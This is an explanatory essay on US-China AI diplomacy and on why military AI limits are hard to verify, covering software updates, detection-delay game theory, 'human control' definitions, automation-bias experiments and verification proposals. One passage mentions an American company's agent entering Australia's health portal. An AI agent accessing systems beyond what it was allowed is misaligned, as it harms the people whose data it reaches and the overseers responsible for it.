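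Some Americans want to slow AI development anyway. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. To pass such a law, she would have to persuade colleagues who believe China would then overtake the United States. A credible Chinese commitment would help her more than another warning from an American executive.

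### Allies and smaller states

The rivalry already affects countries outside the dialogue. Under the November rule, companies need American licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling to China. Buyers headquartered in America are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so a Malaysian company may wait for a licence while a nearby American competitor imports the same chips. None of the five countries takes part in the US-China talks, although Indonesia and Brazil have joined China's new AI organisation. National Law Review explains that American officials will consider how effective each country's own export controls are when they judge applications. Tightening those controls is therefore the clearest way for the five governments to help their companies.

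Taiwan fears the opposite, that the United States and China will get on too well. Harding writes that Trump's remarks about arms sales caused anxiety in Taipei as well as Washington. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that American policy had not changed, and Taiwan's government said it had heard nothing about any change to the sales.

India, Japan and Australia also worry about American resolve. Trump met their leaders in Manila the evening before he flew to China, and the Los Angeles Times expected them to press him to stay firm with Beijing. He announced more than $85 million to support AI in the region. GZERO Media observes that many other governments prefer not to choose between the United States and China, and side with one on defence and the other on trade.

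Beijing proposes giving other countries a voice in the dialogue and the UN a central role. That would ease the complaint about exclusion and also bring in many governments that share China's dislike of American export controls. Washington could address part of the concern more simply by briefing other governments before and after each session. It could also offer to pass warnings on to them, since an incident channel between only the US and China would not have helped Australia when an American company's agent entered its health portal.

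The risk to other states depends on what the two powers discuss. If they only warn each other about accidents, everyone else loses nothing and may be safer. If they agreed on which models are safe enough to release, they would in effect be setting rules for countries that buy their AI from one or the other.

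## Why is it so hard to limit military AI by agreement?

Nobody has yet designed a limit on AI weapons that both sides could check and that both armed forces would accept. The part of an autonomous weapon that chooses the target is software, which its owner can copy or change without a rival knowing. Inspectors who looked closely enough to judge the software would also learn how to defeat it. Armed forces want AI largely because it acts faster than people do, so a rule that makes it wait for a person removes much of its value to them.

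### Software cannot be counted

American and Soviet negotiators could limit missiles partly because missiles are large and stay where satellites can photograph them. For more certainty, the two sides also used inspectors, who made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

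Inspectors who counted every drone in a warehouse still wouldn't know how many would choose their own targets. Ukraine fields about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software directing them is now the weapon that matters. Ukraine's system, Delta, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians. CSIS expects such software to assign targets and order strikes without an operator soon.

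A weapon can also change categories when its crew switches its operating mode. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing American weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions of autonomy for this reason, and gives the example of a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. An inspector who sees the crew approve each shot one day can't tell from that whether the gun will fire without approval the next.

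Software updates make military AI even harder to limit by agreement. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the Pentagon has ordered its branches to release software through automated pipelines so that new versions can reach units as soon as they pass their tests. If two governments agreed that a person must confirm every target, the confirmation step would be a few lines of code. An update could remove it from ten thousand drones overnight, and another could restore it before inspectors arrived.

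The best evidence so far about a weapon that picks its own target came from its wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation which found that operators sent the drone to the station, where it picked its own target, probably some propane tanks. Investigators worked this out from an Nvidia computer and recognition software in the debris. A rival checking compliance with an agreement in peacetime would have no such debris to examine.

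### What an inspector would learn

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years, and the first agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies instead. None of these methods can show what software a drone is running.

Inspecting military AI can reveal far more about how to defeat a weapon than counting missiles does, which makes it harder for countries to agree on limits. To confirm that a drone cannot attack without approval, an inspector would have to read its code or test it on many scenes. Either method would show which features the drone uses to recognize a tank, how it behaves under jamming and when it stops searching. An enemy could use that information to disguise its tanks.

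Inspecting one drone also reveals little about the others. Each weapon could report a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and inspectors could compare the fingerprints. But a dishonest owner could build hardware that reports the approved fingerprint while running other software.

### Speed is the advantage

Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, shows how AI can save armies staff and time. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, an American corps using Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. The commanders still made the decisions, so they are now among the slowest parts of the process.

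Jamming is another reason for armies to remove people from strike decisions. According to CSIS, most drones need a constant connection to an operator and fall out of the sky or drift off course without it. If a person must approve each strike, the drone needs a working link, which the enemy can jam. An army that followed this rule would lose drones that an army breaking it could still use.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The new text warns that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That warning would give Chinese planners a reason to include the same one in their own doctrine.

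### Neither side wants to be frozen behind

A freeze favors whoever is ahead, and the United States and China are ahead in different areas. By American estimates, China trails in frontier models, so a cap on those would keep it in second place. In drone warfare, the Americans worry about falling behind. CSIS puts Ukraine and Russia in the lead and says that Russia has come closest to a fully autonomous drone. It warns that the United States cannot match what Russia learns in combat "by deliberating".

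Each government would accept a freeze on the kinds of military AI in which it leads, but the other would refuse. Letting the weaker side catch up first would remove its objection but cost the leader its advantage. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, sets the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. A limit that let China catch up would contradict that goal.

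### How soon must cheating come to light?

The payoff example from the discussion of game theory can show how much slow detection matters. One version gives a state 5 for racing alone, 4 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. If the states play only once, both race. But governments face the same rival year after year, and a state may hold back now to avoid a race later.

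Suppose the game repeats with no fixed end. Each state multiplies the next round's payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1, the payoff after that by δ², and so on. A patient government that expects to stay in power has a δ near 1. Both states start by holding back. If one cheats, the other finds out after k rounds, and from then on both race.

A state that keeps the agreement gets 4 in every round, for a total of 4/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 in each of the first k rounds and 2 in each round after that, for a total of (5 − 3δ^k)/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ^k, so restraint holds only if δ^k ≥ 1/3.

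The second column of the table gives the lowest δ at which that is true. The third and fourth columns each change one number. In the third, the agreement is worth only 3 to the state deciding whether to cheat, because it freezes that state behind its rival, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 2/3. In the fourth, the agreement is worth 4 again, but a state that cheats keeps part of its lead after discovery and gets 3 in each later round instead of 2, so the condition is δ^k ≥ 1/2.

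| Rounds before discovery (k) | Equal agreement | State frozen behind | Cheat keeps a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

If cheating is detected immediately, even an impatient government does better by keeping an equal agreement. If governments value each round at 0.8 times the one before (a δ of 0.8), the same agreement survives a four-round delay in detection but collapses at five. If a round lasts three months, ten rounds are two and a half years, and a δ of 0.9 means that a government values next year's security at about two thirds of this year's. Some governments probably plan that patiently, but few could be sure that their rival does. The Soviet Union hid most of its biological weapons programme for far longer than two and a half years.

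The last column is the most worrying for AI. A state that has secretly trained its drones on two years of exercises keeps the benefit of that training after its rival finds out. If the lasting lead is worth 4 or more a round, the agreement fails for every δ below 1.

The model leaves out false alarms. Armed forces update software all the time, so a rival may mistake a routine update for a breach. If the punishment is to race for ever, a single error ends the agreement. Governments can ask for an explanation before they retaliate, but that gives a real cheat more time.

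### What would "human control" have to mean?

Many proposals call for people to stay in control of weapons instead of counting the weapons. Military writers usually speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve an attack, or "on the loop", who watches and can step in. They call a weapon that needs neither "out of the loop". Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal categories. A promise of human control can be checked only if it specifies who decides, with what information and in how much time. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding specifies none of these.

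The American position on who makes military decisions is changing. The new targeting doctrine describes an expected shift from current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Trump's memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A swarm would meet that definition even if the officer monitoring it called off the attack only after the first mistake.

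A US Senate committee has tried to be more exact. Its draft defence bill for 2027, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon would also have to send them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. Engineers can test whether a weapon meets most of these requirements. But the bill keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't specify how much time a person must have to exercise that judgment.

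Good information matters as much as human control over the decision to fire. In August 2009 Ray Ramos, then an American Ranger officer in Afghanistan, authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the enemy. They were wrong, and two Rangers were wounded, even though a person was fully in control. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) still wants people to make such decisions in close combat, where fighters hide among civilians, but he thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped him. Several targeting experts also suggested to Bloomberg that automatic checks against public maps could catch anomalies for a person to review. A blanket ban on AI in targeting would rule out these uses too.

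Time is the easiest of the three to measure. A commander who receives 120 proposed targets an hour has thirty seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can approve only six an hour. An agreement could cap approvals per officer per hour, and anyone with the records could count them.

Without records, outsiders can't settle basic facts. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each one. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept.

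Governments have so far avoided being this specific. In September 2026, American and Russian delegates had the UN's draft rules changed to remove a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites a Washington Post report.

### Do people check what the machine tells them?

Even a rule that gave an officer time and information would fail if the officer simply agreed with the computer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine that is right, is called algorithm aversion. In 2003, Patriot missile crews relied on automated identification that failed, and three people died in two accidents. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's computer, which had correctly identified the aircraft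 as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

The largest experiment on the question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city residents. Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft.

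In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had finished its training and whether its advice was correct. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

A little knowledge of AI seems to produce more trust in it than either none or a lot. The estimated chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which is worrying because pictures in war are rarely clear. They followed the human adviser more when both advisers had finished training, but preferred the algorithm when both were still in training.

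The percentages measure deference more than bias, because some of the advice was right and switching wasn't always an error. Also, no lives depended on the answers.

Soldiers may do better. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found them less prone to both mistakes than 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This is encouraging for those who want to make human control real through training, but the cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and the researchers say they cannot prove that military education caused the difference.

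More reliable systems may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose system has been right five hundred times will find it hard to question the next answer. If a treaty required his approval, inspectors could confirm that he gave it without knowing whether he had thought about the decision.

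### American and Chinese policies and programmes

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a public directive from the US Department of Defense, requires extra reviews of autonomous weapons. In June Trump gave the Pentagon ninety days to update it. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public.

The same memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon because it insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Suppliers might have served as an outside check on how an army used their models, but Washington has now tried to prevent this.

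China does not seem to have published an equivalent of the directive. In a 2021 position paper for the UN, its government wrote that weapons should stay under human control and people should be able to halt them at any time. Chinese military authors put more weight on speed. The 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the American analyst Elsa Kania, describes Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds. Kitsch Liao, who says the Chinese army wants AI for the same reason, told VOA he expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

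The American and Chinese governments both promise human control in public while their officers prepare for battles that may not leave time for it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", two months after the new doctrine had included a prediction to the contrary. The main difference between the two countries is how much outsiders can see. American journalists obtained the doctrine, and senators argue over the rules in open session. China's rivals have to infer its practice from white papers, journal articles and displays of equipment.

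American programmes are growing quickly. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget, CSIS reports. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is to start operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The army wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and mine-clearing systems in service by the 2028 budget year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee that wrote the rules on human judgement also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

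China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged "robot wolves" at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Foreign officers can measure the aircraft at a parade, but they can't see whether the aircraft can choose a target without a human.

### What could still be agreed

The most developed proposals for verification concern chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have states gather nearly all AI chips into declared sites that inspectors can monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how both sides would watch the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants under START, while cameras inside would show whether anyone removed or altered chips. It rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years. Sites that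 mix older and newer chips are harder to assess. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests protecting trade secrets by letting inspectors examine only a few racks, chosen at random, for signs of tampering.

None of this has been put into practice, and it would limit the training of large models more than the use of weapons. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried its computer on board, so inspectors at data centres would not have seen it.

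Records of decisions address the problem more directly. The Senate draft, which is not law, would make American forces keep data on target selection and a central file of failures and near misses. A rival would need some assurance that nobody had rewritten the records afterwards. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to provide this. After each attack, the army would store evidence that a person had approved it, such as the officer's name, the picture on the screen and the time, and give the other side only a digital fingerprint of that file. In a later dispute, the army would open the file so the other side could check that the fingerprint matched.

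The method protects secrets, because nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. It would show that a record had not changed since the day of the attack, but not that it was true when the army made it. It might still expose cheating sooner, for example if a state had fired a thousand weapons but registered only six hundred approvals.

Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions needs less checking because governments have little reason to cheat, though a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system in the 1980s for that reason. The Senate draft would turn the American half of the Lima promise into law by forbidding AI to decide on a launch or detonation. It would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. Legislation would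 make the promise firmer, since a president can cancel guidance. Trump's June memorandum cancelled a 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had barred AI from replacing people in nuclear decisions.

Rules of conduct don't need inspectors if they govern what a weapon does in sight of the other side. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to keep safe distances and not to stage mock attacks. Washington and Beijing could extend those terms to uncrewed craft, and add a rule that a craft must turn back if it loses contact with its operators. A captain would notice most breaches within minutes, so k would be close to zero. Such rules would also suit the places where the two forces meet. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work acceptably in open ocean and high in the air, where there is little to confuse them.

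These rules could prevent a malfunctioning drone from starting a war over Taiwan, though they would not limit what either side builds, and neither side would follow them during such a war. The two governments would argue about the distance, since Beijing wants American craft further from its coast, but each could use radar to check whether the other was complying.
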